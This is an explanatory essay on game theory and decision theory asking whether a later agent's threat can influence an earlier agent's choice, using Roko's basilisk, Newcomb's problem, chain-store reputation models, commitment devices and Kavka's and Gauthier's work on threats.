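# Threats from future agents: whether a later agent's threat can change an earlier agent's choice

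## What it means for a later agent to threaten an earlier one

A threat from a future agent is one whose maker will act, or come into existence, only after the target has chosen. Suppose Alice chooses first and Bob chooses later. Bob wants Alice's help and might punish her for withholding it. By the time he can act, she has already helped or declined, and he cannot change that. The question is whether what Bob would do later can still give Alice a reason to help now.

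The question became famous through Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user named Roko posted in 2010 on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Roko imagined a future superintelligent AI, otherwise benevolent, that punishes people who knew it might exist but did not help create it. Nuclear deterrence has the same structure, since a state can retaliate only after an attack. Some dealings between older and younger generations share this structure too.

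### The basic game

A game, in the technical sense, is a situation in which an agent has to anticipate how others will respond to her. The 2017 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates this by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. Only mass, force and slope matter when kicking the rock, but the person may dodge or hit back.

In the basic game, Alice moves first and either helps or declines. If she helps, the game ends. If she declines, Bob sees this and either punishes her or leaves her alone.

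```
Alice --- helps ------------------------------> (-2, 5)
  |
  +------ declines ---> Bob --- does nothing --> (0, 0)
                         |
                         +----- punishes ------> (-10, -1)
```

In each pair, Alice's payoff comes first and Bob's second. If Alice helps, she loses 2, in time, money or something else she gives up, and Bob gains 5. If Bob punishes her, she loses 10 and he loses 1, because punishing uses effort or resources he could have spent on something he values. If she declines to help and he does nothing, both payoffs stay at 0.

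So Alice would most like to decline and go unpunished, but she would rather help than be punished. Bob would most like her help, but if she refuses, he would rather do nothing than punish her at a loss to himself. If Alice thinks that declining would bring punishment with probability *q*, her expected payoff is −10*q* from declining and −2 from helping. She does better to help whenever *q* is above 0.2, so even a threat she doubts can change her choice if the punishment is large enough.

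The current edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that a payoff has to cover everything a player cares about, including other people. If Bob enjoys revenge, or worries about his reputation among people he will meet later, his payoffs must reflect those motives from the start. If he gained 1 from punishing, he would be playing a different game, so an argument that adds such a motive partway through proves nothing about the original game.

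The tree also assumes that Bob knows what Alice did. In game theory, the order of play matters because it affects what players know when they choose, and clock time matters only if it affects that knowledge. If Bob acted a century after Alice but could not find out whether she had helped, he could not make his punishment depend on her choice, and the game would be the same as if they had chosen simultaneously.

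The other assumption is that Bob never punishes Alice if she helps. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, points out that a threat has no influence on people who expect punishment whatever they do, so it must come with a promise of better treatment for those who comply. The basic game assumes that Bob keeps this promise, which is a generous assumption about a distant and poorly understood agent. If Alice expected Bob to punish her just as often when she helped as when she didn't, his threat would give her no reason to help.

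### Threats, promises and equilibria

A threat is a plan to harm someone if they do not comply, where carrying it out would also leave the threatener worse off. Bob threatens to take 10 from Alice if she declines, though he would lose 1 by doing so. *The Art of Commitment*, by the economist Schelling, is about threats that are hard to make because they commit a country to an act it might prefer not to take, and Bob's threat is hard to make for the same reason.

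A promise is a plan to benefit someone if they comply, where keeping the promise leaves the promiser worse off. Suppose Bob offered to pay Alice 3 for her help. If she helped and he paid, Alice would end up with 1 and Bob with 2, both better than 0. But once she had helped, Bob would gain by keeping his 3. Promises therefore have the same weakness as threats, because both require Bob to make himself worse off after Alice has chosen.

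Bob has to keep a promise that works, which leaves him with 2, but he never has to carry out a threat that works, so he ends with the full 5. That makes threats attractive to people in Bob's position, but it also makes it hard for them to build a record of following through. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, a forum summary of an earlier book by Schelling, notes that someone who has kept four promises has given you grounds to trust the fifth, whereas four successful threats give you no new evidence about whether the threatener would carry one out.

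Game theorists represent such plans as strategies. A strategy specifies what a player would do at every point where she might have to choose. Alice has two strategies, to help or to decline. Bob also has two, to punish if she declines or never to punish, and he has a strategy even if Alice helps and he never gets to move. The table shows the payoffs for each combination, again with Alice's first.

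| | Bob would punish a refusal | Bob would never punish |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice helps** | −2, 5 | −2, 5 |
| **Alice declines** | −10, −1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. For the pair in which Alice helps and Bob would punish a refusal to be an equilibrium, Alice's payoff must be at least as high as the one below it, where Bob's plan is the same but she refuses. Bob's payoff must also be at least as high as the one beside it, where Alice still helps but his plan is different.

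This test does not check plans for situations that never come about. If Alice helps, Bob's plan to punish does not lower his payoff, even if he would not want to carry it out. A subgame-perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965 according to Wikipedia's *Game theory*, is a Nash equilibrium whose plans stay optimal at every point of the game, including points never reached. In the basic game, this means also checking what Bob would do if Alice declined. His threat is credible if he would then have reason to carry it out, but with these payoffs he would do better not to, since punishing gives him −1 and not punishing gives him 0.

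### Newcomb's problem

Both equilibrium concepts assume that each player knows how to compare her options. Philosophers disagree about how she should compare them, especially when one agent can predict another. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) first published in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*.

A chooser faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor has already studied her and has put the million in the opaque box only if it expected her to take just that box. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which the predictor has been right 99% of the time.

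If she treats her own choice as evidence about the prediction, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, while taking both has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. On the other hand, the million is already in the box or it isn't, and the transparent box adds $1,000 in either case: taking both gives her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the million is there, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it isn't.

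*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) shows that the conflict arises with any predictor better than blind guessing, if the prize is large enough. With Newcomb's usual sums and a predictor equally accurate for both kinds of chooser, accuracy just above 50.05% is enough. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) uses this fact to describe versions that could be staged, with a predictor who relies on ordinary statistical patterns. He thinks taking both boxes is plainly right in those versions, though not everyone will find it obvious. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, 39% favoured taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31% favoured taking one.

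### Causes, correlations and predictions

**Causal decision theory** is the rule to choose the act with the best causal effects, holding the past fixed. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist takes both boxes because taking the second cannot empty the first. In the basic game, if she expects Bob to punish her for declining, she counts the punishment against declining, because her refusal would cause it.

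**Evidential decision theory** is the rule to choose the act that would be the best news about the state of the world. Learning that you had taken one box would be excellent news, so an evidential decision theorist takes one. The two rules differ because an act can be a sign of something without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If it lands heads, that is some evidence the next toss will be heads too, though the first toss doesn't affect the second.

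Counting what an act indicates as a reason for or against it can lead to odd advice. In a well-known thought experiment, a lesion makes people love smoking and also, 99% of the time, gives them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. On the standard reading, an evidential decision theorist gives up smoking because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though giving it up does nothing to prevent cancer.

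Yudkowsky and Soares argue that prediction deserves separate treatment from correlations of this kind, even though it resembles them. A good predictor models the chooser's reasoning, whereas a lesion does not. They compare the chooser and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure the other does too, because both carry out the same computation. A coincidence such as both calculators being pink would not link them in this way.

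Under policy-selecting theories, such as updateless and functional decision theory, an agent chooses the best general rule for responding, counting the rule's effect on those who predict it. A functional decision theorist chooses the output of her decision procedure that would have the best results if the procedure and every accurate model of it produced that output. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem because the predictor's model of her would have reached the same answer. She also smokes in the lesion case, where nothing models her. But she has to reason about what would follow if her procedure gave an answer it doesn't give, which is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists, and call this functional decision theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

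The choice of decision theory matters for Bob as well as for Alice. In a problem known as Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. A causal or evidential decision theorist would not pay once in the city, because paying would then gain her nothing. She therefore cannot honestly say in the desert that she will pay, so the driver leaves her there. A functional decision theorist would pay, so she gets the lift. Bob's position is like the traveller's in the city, because punishing Alice would leave him 1 worse off and come too late to change her refusal. Whether a functional decision theorist in his place would punish her depends on how people like Alice respond to agents who punish.

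According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, causal decision theorists can reply that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the predictor makes its prediction, but not rational to take one box when the time comes to choose. On this view, Bob might have had excellent reasons to become someone who punishes refusals, yet have no reason to punish this one. Yudkowsky and Soares think it strange for the correct theory to advise people to stop following it. The disagreement is partly about whether "rational" describes acts or the dispositions that produce them. It is hard to avoid taking a side when considering threats, because the disposition to carry out a threat may be beneficial even though carrying it out never is.

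### How a later agent could matter to Alice

**Alice may still be alive when Bob acts.** In the basic game, the −10 is a punishment she suffers after she declines to help. Her refusal causes the punishment, so no influence runs backwards in time, and all three kinds of theory allow her to count it. But the −10 applies only if Bob can harm her or something she cares about. If she will be dead by then and cares about nothing he could harm, the −10 becomes 0, and helping leaves her 2 worse off than declining.

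**Alice may foresee what Bob will do.** A threat works through a belief that Alice holds now, based on what she can know now, such as Bob's likely payoffs or the institutions that will bind him. The later punishment does not cause that belief. She therefore helps a harmless Bob if she wrongly expects him to punish her, and declines to help a vengeful Bob if she wrongly expects him to let her off. In the second case, his willingness to punish gains him nothing. Foresight can also work against later agents. In an example drawn from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century political philosopher, I promise to help build your house if you first help build mine. Once mine is finished, I can save myself the labour by breaking my word. If you foresee this, you will not start on my house. Hobbes's remedy was a government that punishes people who break promises, so that people do better by keeping them.

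**Somebody may predict or model Alice.** In the basic game, Bob acts after Alice and can look up what she did, so he doesn't need to predict her. Prediction matters when somebody settles Bob's plan by working out how Alice would respond to it. Suppose that before Alice chooses, Bob's designers build him to punish refusals only if they predict that she would give in to a Bob who punishes them. Her way of reasoning can then affect which Bob she faces. A causal decision theorist treats his design as fixed by the time she chooses. An evidential decision theorist treats her choice as evidence about the design. A policy-selecting theorist gives the response that she would want the designers to have predicted.

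Wolpert and Benford argue in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2010) that nothing in Newcomb's problem changes if the "prediction" comes after the choice. On their account, the two camps disagree because they assume different links between choice and prediction. One-boxers take the probability of each prediction given each choice as fixed, while two-boxers assume that they can choose independently of the prediction. If they are right, the fact that Bob comes later doesn't by itself rule out a Newcomb-like threat. A causal decision theorist can reasonably answer that a "prediction" made after her choice and in response to it is an effect of that choice. She would then take one box too, and there would be no puzzle left.

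Very accurate modelling may also bring the theories into agreement. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the chooser's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, as it would be if the right pattern of processing is enough for experience (the functionalist view of the mind), the chooser cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. Her choice might then cause the predictor to fill the box, so causal decision theory recommends taking only that box, provided the simulated chooser cares what the real one takes home. With the usual sums of money, a chance of about one in a thousand of being the simulation would be enough to justify this choice. If Alice seriously suspected that Bob or his designers were simulating her, she would be in a similar position and could treat his response as an ordinary effect of what she does.

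## Why the agent who moves last has no reason to punish

Backward induction solves a game by starting at the last move and working back to the first. In the basic game Bob moves last, and he doesn't punish Alice because doing so would lower his payoff by 1. Alice can work this out before she chooses, so she compares −2 for helping with 0 for declining, and declines. Both end with 0, and Bob doesn't get the help, which would have been worth 5 to him.

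The size of the punishment makes no difference. If Bob could take 10,000 from Alice instead of 10, he would still lose 1 by doing it, and Alice would still have no reason to expect it. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions under which threats work, has an example in which one person can pay $500 to destroy all of another's $10,000, and threatens to do so unless she receives $1,000. If the victim refuses, carrying out the threat costs the threatener $500 and gains her nothing. The essay suggests that people might ignore threats from causal decision theorists for this reason. Alice would have no more reason to fear an evidential decision theorist in Bob's place. He has already seen her decline, so punishing her could not give him evidence that she chose differently.

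### The equilibrium in which the threat works

The basic game has another Nash equilibrium, in which Bob plans to punish a refusal and Alice helps. Neither gains by changing strategy alone. If Alice declined, her payoff would fall from −2 to −10. If Bob dropped his plan, he would still get 5, because Alice helps anyway.

This is an equilibrium only because Bob never has to act on his plan. Subgame perfection rules it out, because he would have no reason to punish Alice if she did decline. Kreps and Wilson (1982) make the same point in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* about a monopolist who threatens a price war against any firm that enters its market. Once a firm has entered, a price war would be irrational, so the firm should not expect one.

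Kamiński (2017) writes that Schelling's idea of an incredible threat was intuitive but hard to formalise. Selten's definition captured it and also ruled out other unreasonable equilibria that don't involve threats.

### Yudkowsky's objection to the basilisk

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, made this argument on Reddit in 2014 when he explained why he thought Roko's basilisk did not work. The most obvious obstacle, he wrote, is that a future agent has no incentive to carry out the threat, because doing so uses up resources and gains it nothing. By then, punishing people can't change how much they helped. Commenters on LessWrong had objected to Roko's post on similar grounds in 2010.

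In the basic game, the wasted resources are the 1 that Bob loses by punishing Alice. The objection is, if anything, stronger for the otherwise benevolent agent that Roko imagined. If Bob cared about Alice's losses a tenth as much as his own, punishing her would leave him worse off by 2 instead of 1.

Yudkowsky pointed out that this version of the objection relies on causal decision theory, which he rejects. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Anyone who thinks rational players can cooperate in a single round has some reason to doubt the objection too. Yudkowsky also had other objections, about how much people and future agents could know about each other.

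The objection also assumes that punishing Alice brings Bob nothing he values. If punishing her did bring him something he values, his payoff from it might rise above 0, and the threat would then be credible without any change in decision theory.

### Punishing Alice to deter others

Suppose that people who come later would see Bob punish Alice and would then be more willing to do what he wants. Let *g* be the value to him of their extra compliance. At his turn he now compares −1 + *g* with 0, so he punishes if *g* is greater than 1. Alice then helps, because −2 is better than −10. If one more person faced the same choice after her, and that person's help was also worth 5 to Bob, he would gain from punishing Alice if it raised the chance of that help by more than 20 percentage points.

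Businesses may have had this motive. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, describe the price wars that broke out when Procter & Gamble brought Folger's coffee into local eastern U.S. markets, where it competed with Maxwell House. They think the price wars may have been central to the company's decision to stay out of New York City.

However, it is surprisingly hard to derive a positive *g* from the theory. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) imagined a store with branches in a series of towns, usually given as 20, and one potential competitor in each. He used the story to present a game and warned against reading it as a model of real business. Suppose Bob takes the place of the store, and 20 people decide in turn whether to help him, each seeing what happened to those before. The payoffs each time are those of the basic game. It seems obvious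 that Bob should punish the first few refusals, because if punishing two people frightened the other 18 into helping, he would end with 88.

Backward induction gives Bob 0. When the twentieth person declines, there is nobody left for a punishment to influence, so Bob doesn't punish her. She can foresee this and will decline whatever he has done before. Punishing the nineteenth person therefore cannot change what the twentieth does, so Bob doesn't punish the nineteenth either. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth, and so on back to the first, so *g* is 0 at every stage.

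Milgrom and Roberts point out the odd implication that even if Bob had punished all 19 people before her, the twentieth should still be completely confident that he would spare her. Selten found the reasoning valid but the behaviour implausible, and called the conflict a paradox. He thought well-informed players would not follow the theory, and tried to explain this by the limits of human rationality.

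The argument holds only if there is a known last person. If the line of people never ended, a credible threat would be easy to construct, though the game would also have many other equilibria, as Milgrom and Roberts show for firms. Suppose everyone helps as long as Bob has punished every refusal so far, and nobody helps once he lets a refusal go unpunished. Punishing lowers his payoff by 1 now and preserves a gain of 5 from each later person. That is worthwhile unless he values each encounter less than a sixth as much as the one before it.

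### How a small doubt restores the threat

The argument also works only if Bob's payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, had already proposed that players should assign a probability to every later choice, as Alice does when she asks whether her chance of punishment is above 20%. Kreps and Wilson kept the finite line of people but made each of them slightly unsure whom they were facing.

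The game they analyse is the basic game in different units. Adding 2 to each of Alice's payoffs and dividing by 10 turns −2, 0 and −10 into their 0, 0.2 and −0.8, and changes none of her choices. Their results therefore apply directly to Bob. Suppose people think he might be vengeful, meaning that he would rather punish a refusal than let it go. If he isn't, his preferences are the same as in the basic game.

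Suppose Alice is second to last in the line, and she and the last person both think there is a 10% chance that Bob is vengeful. The last person knows that an ordinary Bob would spare her, so she helps only if she thinks the chance that he is vengeful is above 20%. If Alice declines and Bob spares her, he reveals that he is ordinary, and the last person declines too. If he punishes Alice, the last person has to consider how often an ordinary Bob would have done the same.

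In equilibrium, an ordinary Bob punishes Alice four times in nine. If he always punished her, the punishment would carry no information, so the last person's estimate of the chance that he is vengeful would stay at 10%, and he would lose 1 for nothing. If he never punished her, he could gain by deviating, because a single punishment would convince the last person that he was vengeful and win him 5. When he punishes four times in nine, seeing a punishment raises the last person's estimate to exactly 20%. This leaves her indifferent about helping, and she helps one time in five. A one-in-five chance of gaining 5 is worth 1, so *g* equals the 1 he loses by punishing, and Bob is indifferent between punishing Alice and sparing her.

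Alice therefore faces a 50% chance of punishment, made up of 10% from a vengeful Bob and 40% from an ordinary Bob pretending to be vengeful. She prefers helping if the chance of punishment is above 20%, so she helps. Each additional person in the line cuts the probability of a vengeful Bob needed for the threat to work by a factor of five.

| People still to choose, counting the one choosing now | She helps if she puts the chance of a vengeful Bob above |
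|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% |
| 5 | 0.032% |

With 20 people and a doubt of one in a thousand, the first 16 help. The seventeenth declines because her chance of punishment is only 12.5% by then. An ordinary Bob can expect 80 in total, compared with nothing if everyone were certain he was ordinary. Kreps and Wilson show that, except at borderline values of the doubt, play must follow this course in any equilibrium where each player's plan is optimal at every point and nobody takes a punishment as a sign that Bob is ordinary.

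Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result with a model in which the firm certainly loses by fighting, but its rivals suspect that it may be following a fixed rule, such as always fighting. As these suspicions shrink towards zero, fights become vanishingly rare, yet the prospect of one still deters some rivals. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that the same effect could arise even if everyone knew the firm's true payoffs, provided they were unsure whether the others knew them.

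### Whether a future agent could use a reputation

These models apply only if some people choose after seeing how Bob treated someone else. Everyone Roko's agent would punish chooses before it exists, so none of them can see it punish anyone, and it can't build a reputation among them however many there are. With the basic game's payoffs, each of them is in the same position as the last person in the table, and helping makes sense only if the chance of punishment is at least 20%.

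The agent might still want to impress people who live after it comes into existence. It would no longer need help coming into existence, so it would have to demand something else from them, such as obedience or resources. Punishing Alice would show them how it treats people who didn't help create it, but they would have to guess whether it treats disobedience the same way. Punishing someone who had just disobeyed would be clearer evidence. *g* could therefore be less than 1 even if the agent had a large audience.

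*g* could also be negative. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that carrying out a threat can earn respect and make later threats more believable, as it may for the mafia. But it can also make others less willing to cooperate, and it rules out future trade with the victim. The paper tentatively concludes that these effects hurt the threatener in most cases.

The people Bob threatens can have reputations of their own. In a second model by Kreps and Wilson, the monopolist repeatedly faces a single rival, who may be a stubborn type that would enter even if a fight were certain. An ordinary rival then has a reason to keep entering, hoping to pass for a stubborn one, and the monopolist has a reason to keep fighting. Both lose money until one gives way. If Alice were to meet Bob repeatedly, his willingness to punish her would no longer be enough to secure her help from the start.

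### Punishing out of a taste for retribution

Bob might also punish Alice because he wants to. If punishing her gave him satisfaction worth more than 1, he would do it even without an audience. Telling her beforehand would then be closer to a warning than a threat, because punishing her would no longer leave him worse off.

Many people do seem to have such a taste. The best-known evidence comes from a public-goods game that the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran in an experiment published in 2002. Each player in a group of four had 20 money units and decided how many to put into a common pool. In the version that *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* describes, the experimenters multiply the pool by 1.6 and divide it equally among the four players, regardless of what each contributed. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32. If one keeps her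 20 while the others contribute theirs, she ends with 44 and they end with 24. Each unit contributed returns only 0.4 to the contributor, so a player who cares only about her own money contributes nothing.

Fehr and Gächter's participants played six rounds like this and six in which they could punish one another after seeing what each had contributed. A player could give up one unit to take three from someone else, according to Macmillan's textbook summary, *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*. Contributions fell from round to round without punishment, but according to Sigmund (2007) they quickly rose to almost 100% when players could punish.

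The participants who punished were in much the same position as Bob. The free rider had already kept her money, and punishing her could not bring it back. The experimenters formed new groups between rounds, and players knew they would never meet the same person twice. Sigmund points out that if a punished free rider contributed more later, only strangers would benefit. A player who cared only about her own earnings would therefore never have punished anyone, and backward induction predicts that the option to punish would have made no difference.

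*The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* reports that people frequently punish even when others cannot immediately observe it. This counts against the possibility that participants were still trying to deter others out of a habit formed in ordinary life, where reputations matter. Fehr and Gächter argued that free riding makes people who have cooperated angry enough to pay to punish it. Anger may not precisely predict what people do, however. In a survey for the field study *Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations*, respondents said that a large violation would bother them about 12% more than a small one, but people in the field did not punish the large one more.

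This is evidence that some agents will pay to punish when it is too late to gain anything, so backward induction from purely selfish payoffs can wrongly predict what Bob will do if he is human. It is much weaker evidence about other kinds of agent, because the participants had human emotions and had just lost out to someone in their own group. Even among humans, experiments in 15 diverse populations found some willingness to punish in all of them but large differences in how much. The results have some bearing on what Bob would do if he is a later generation, angry about what Alice's generation failed to do. A machine would have a taste for retribution only if its design or training had produced one, and that taste would also have to extend to people who had declined to help create the machine. Fehr and Gächter's experiment doesn't indicate how likely that is.

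## Committing the later agent to punish before the earlier one chooses

A reputation helps Bob only if people who have yet to choose can see what he does, and he may not want retribution. He can make his threat credible more directly by committing in advance to punish a refusal, whatever he would prefer when the time comes.

We can represent this by adding a move at the start of the basic game. Bob either commits himself, so that punishment follows automatically if Alice declines, or stays free to decide later. Alice sees which he chose. Her payoff still comes first in each pair.

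```
Bob --- commits -------> Alice --- helps -------> (-2, 5)
 |                         |
 |                         +------ declines ----> (-10, -1)
 |
 +----- stays free ----> the basic game --------> (0, 0)
```

If Bob doesn't commit, Alice declines and both get 0, as before. If he commits, Alice gets −2 for helping and −10 for declining, so she helps. Bob therefore commits, because he gets 5 if he does and 0 if he doesn't. The subgame-perfect outcome is now (−2, 5).

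Bob would still lose 1 by punishing her, and he gains only because he has given up the option of sparing her. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Kavka credits Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with observing that someone who wants to deter others can benefit from having fewer options.

Bob would give up anything up to 5 for the ability to commit. He would also accept a large risk of failure. If Alice declines anyway with probability *d*, out of stubbornness or by mistake, committing is worth 5(1 − *d*) − *d*, or 5 − 6*d*, which is more than 0 as long as *d* is below 5/6.

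### What makes a commitment work

Bob has to commit before Alice chooses, and the commitment has to be visible to her and hard to undo. Timing matters because, once she has declined, Bob has no more reason to commit to punishing her than to punish her outright.

Bob's commitment has to be visible, because a secret one doesn't change what Alice believes. She doesn't have to be certain of it, though. If she thinks an uncommitted Bob would spare her, a chance above 20% that he is committed is enough to change her choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the Spanish conqueror Cortez burned his ships where the Aztecs could see them, leaving his soldiers no way to retreat. The Aztecs concluded that he must have good reasons for his confidence and withdrew without a fight.

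A deposit shows why the third condition matters. Suppose Bob deposits 2 with a friend, who may keep it if Alice refuses to help and Bob doesn't punish her. Bob would then lose 2 by sparing her but only 1 by punishing her, so he seems committed. But once Alice has refused, Bob can offer the friend 0.5 to return the deposit anyway. Bob then loses 0.5 instead of 1, and the friend gains 0.5 instead of nothing. If Alice foresees this bargain, the deposit gives her no reason to help.

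A doomsday machine is the extreme case of a commitment that nobody can undo. It is an imaginary device that would destroy everyone, including its owner, if an enemy attacked. In the film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built one that nobody can switch off, but has not yet announced it because its leader was saving the news for a party congress. An American general sends his bombers to attack, and the machine doesn't deter him because he doesn't know it exists.

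Such a machine is also not worth using unless it is almost certain to deter Alice. If Bob lost 1,000 instead of 1 by punishing her, committing would be worthwhile only if the chance of her declining anyway was below about 0.5%.

### Who could commit an agent who does not exist yet

Bob cannot commit himself before he exists. If Alice chooses before then, somebody else has to do it for him.

Kavka describes how a defender can make a threat more believable by handing control of the punishment to a "retaliation-agent". Writers on deterrence had considered using people with a strong desire to punish or machines that retaliate automatically. Kavka adds the defender's own future self, altered so that it will be willing to retaliate. Bob could play this role for his builder, Carol. We will assume that she values Alice's help and minds the losses from carrying out the punishment exactly as Bob does.

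If Carol builds Bob before Alice chooses, she takes his place at the start of the tree above. She can build a Bob who must punish refusals or one who is free to spare Alice. The first gets her 5 and the second 0, so she builds the punishing Bob and Alice helps. The threat works, but it is Carol's threat, and Bob only carries it out, like the doomsday machine. Carol is alive when Alice chooses, has already made her move, and can show Alice what she has built.

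If Carol builds Bob after Alice chooses, the order of moves is different. The second payoff in each pair is now Carol's.

```
Alice --- helps ------------------------------------------> (-2, 5)
  |
  +------ declines ---> Carol --- builds a harmless Bob --> (0, 0)
                          |
                          +------ builds a punishing Bob -> (-10, -1)
```

If Alice refuses, Carol gets −1 from building a punishing Bob and 0 from building a harmless one. She would therefore build the harmless one, and Alice can foresee this, so she refuses. Carol has the same problem as the last mover. She could announce before Alice chooses that she will build a punishing Bob, but she would still be free to change the design.

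This result assumes that Carol loses something if Bob punishes Alice. If she cared only about getting Alice's help, both designs would give her a payoff of 0 after a refusal, so she would be indifferent between them. There would then be a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which Carol would build the punishing Bob if Alice refused, and Alice helps because she expects this. A slight preference for the harmless design, perhaps out of pity for Alice, would eliminate this equilibrium.

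Roko's agent wants help with its own creation, so Alice has to choose before there is a finished Bob for her to inspect. A Carol alive today could still try to bind the people who will finish him, perhaps through an organisation's rules. But this would work only if everyone who later worked on the design followed those rules, and any of them could leave the punishment out to avoid its downsides. If Bob could rewrite his own program, he would also have to choose to keep the punishment in.

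### Whether Bob could simply intend to punish

If Bob exists before Alice chooses, it would be easier for him to decide to punish a refusal than to build a machine. Bluffing would be easier still, so suppose Alice can tell a sincere intention from a pretended one. Could a rational Bob form the sincere intention, knowing he would have no reason to act on it?

Kavka considers this problem in the ethics of nuclear deterrence. He imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. If the attack came, the nation would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate, since retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people. Kavka argues that it would still be right to form the intention, because doing so would very probably prevent a catastrophe without harming anyone. Most intentions matter mainly because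 of the acts they lead to, but an intention to retaliate also affects what the enemy does, and if it deters the attack, the nation never retaliates.

Kavka then argues that a rational and morally good agent could not form this intention. Someone who accepts that the reasons against retaliating are conclusive cannot rationally be disposed to retaliate. She might pledge to do it, but that would only be an attempt to form the intention. To succeed, she would probably have to become someone with worse values, for example by going through a programme of re-education. He concludes that it would sometimes be right for good people to try to corrupt themselves.

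Bob's only reason for not punishing Alice is that he would lose 1, so his case doesn't depend on morality. *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) describes another problem that doesn't. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money. If you have the intention at midnight, you will be paid hours before it's time to drink.

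By the afternoon, drinking the toxin can only make you ill for a day. You know this at midnight, so it seems that you cannot intend to drink it, even though intending to would earn you a million dollars. *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* describes this view as widely but not universally held. The puzzle resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, except that the driver wants the traveller's money, whereas the billionaire doesn't care whether you drink.

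If this view is right, a rational Bob can threaten Alice only by changing his options or changing himself, not merely by deciding to punish her.

### Gauthier's defence of threats and his retreat from it

The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that carrying out a failed threat can be rational. He restates the argument in *Assure and Threaten* (1994) before explaining why he gave it up. On the earlier view, an agent weighs the gains if a threat works against the losses if it fails, allowing for the probability of each. If making the threat is better than the alternatives by this measure, it is rational to make it sincerely. If the threat then fails in circumstances the agent had foreseen, it is rational to carry it out.

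Suppose Bob thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice will defy a sincere threat. He gains 5 if she complies and loses 1 if he punishes her, so threatening her has an expected value of 2, compared with 0 for not threatening her. According to Gauthier's earlier view, Bob should make the threat and punish Alice if she defies it, because his expected gain depended on his being willing to punish her.

The philosopher David Lewis replied in *Devil's Bargains* (1984) that it can be rational to commit yourself to irrational behaviour, but that the behaviour is still irrational. Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's calculation made sense only if a prior commitment guaranteed the retaliation. On their view, Bob would need something like the automatic punishment in the first tree.

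On Gauthier's revised view, a rational agent may still keep a commitment when doing so is worse for her at the time, but only if keeping it leaves her better off than if she had never made one. By this test you should drink the toxin, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Gauthier points out that if nothing else would convince the billionaire, it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch with a tube set to deliver the toxin in the morning. Deciding to drink it would earn the same money without the unpleasant night. A critic can agree that the decision would be worth making but still deny that you could rationally drink the toxin when the time came.

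The revised test gives different results for promises and threats. Suppose again that Bob promises Alice 3 for her help. Once she has helped, keeping the promise leaves him with 2, better than the 0 he would have had without making it, so he should keep it. If he threatens her and she declines, punishing her leaves him with −1, worse than the 0 he would have had without the threat, so he has no reason to punish her. Since he can foresee this, he cannot sincerely threaten her.

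Gauthier changed his mind because of what an agent learns when a threat fails. If the time comes for Bob to keep his promise, the promise has worked, because Alice helped him in return for it, but if the time comes to carry out his threat, the threat has failed. He made the threat because he believed it was his best option, and he now knows that it wasn't, however reasonable the gamble was. Carrying it out would mean ignoring this knowledge. Gauthier admits that the change is somewhat embarrassing, since he had defended nuclear deterrence more than once.

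He makes an exception for threats that belong to a general policy. His example is a firm that retaliates whenever competitors cut their prices. A single act of retaliation may lose the firm money, but the policy as a whole may leave it better off than having none. If Bob has a policy of threatening 20 people in turn, he gains overall if at least four of them help, because four helpers bring him 20 and punishing the other 16 costs him 16. Bob would then have reason to punish even the twentieth person, whom backward induction implies he would spare.

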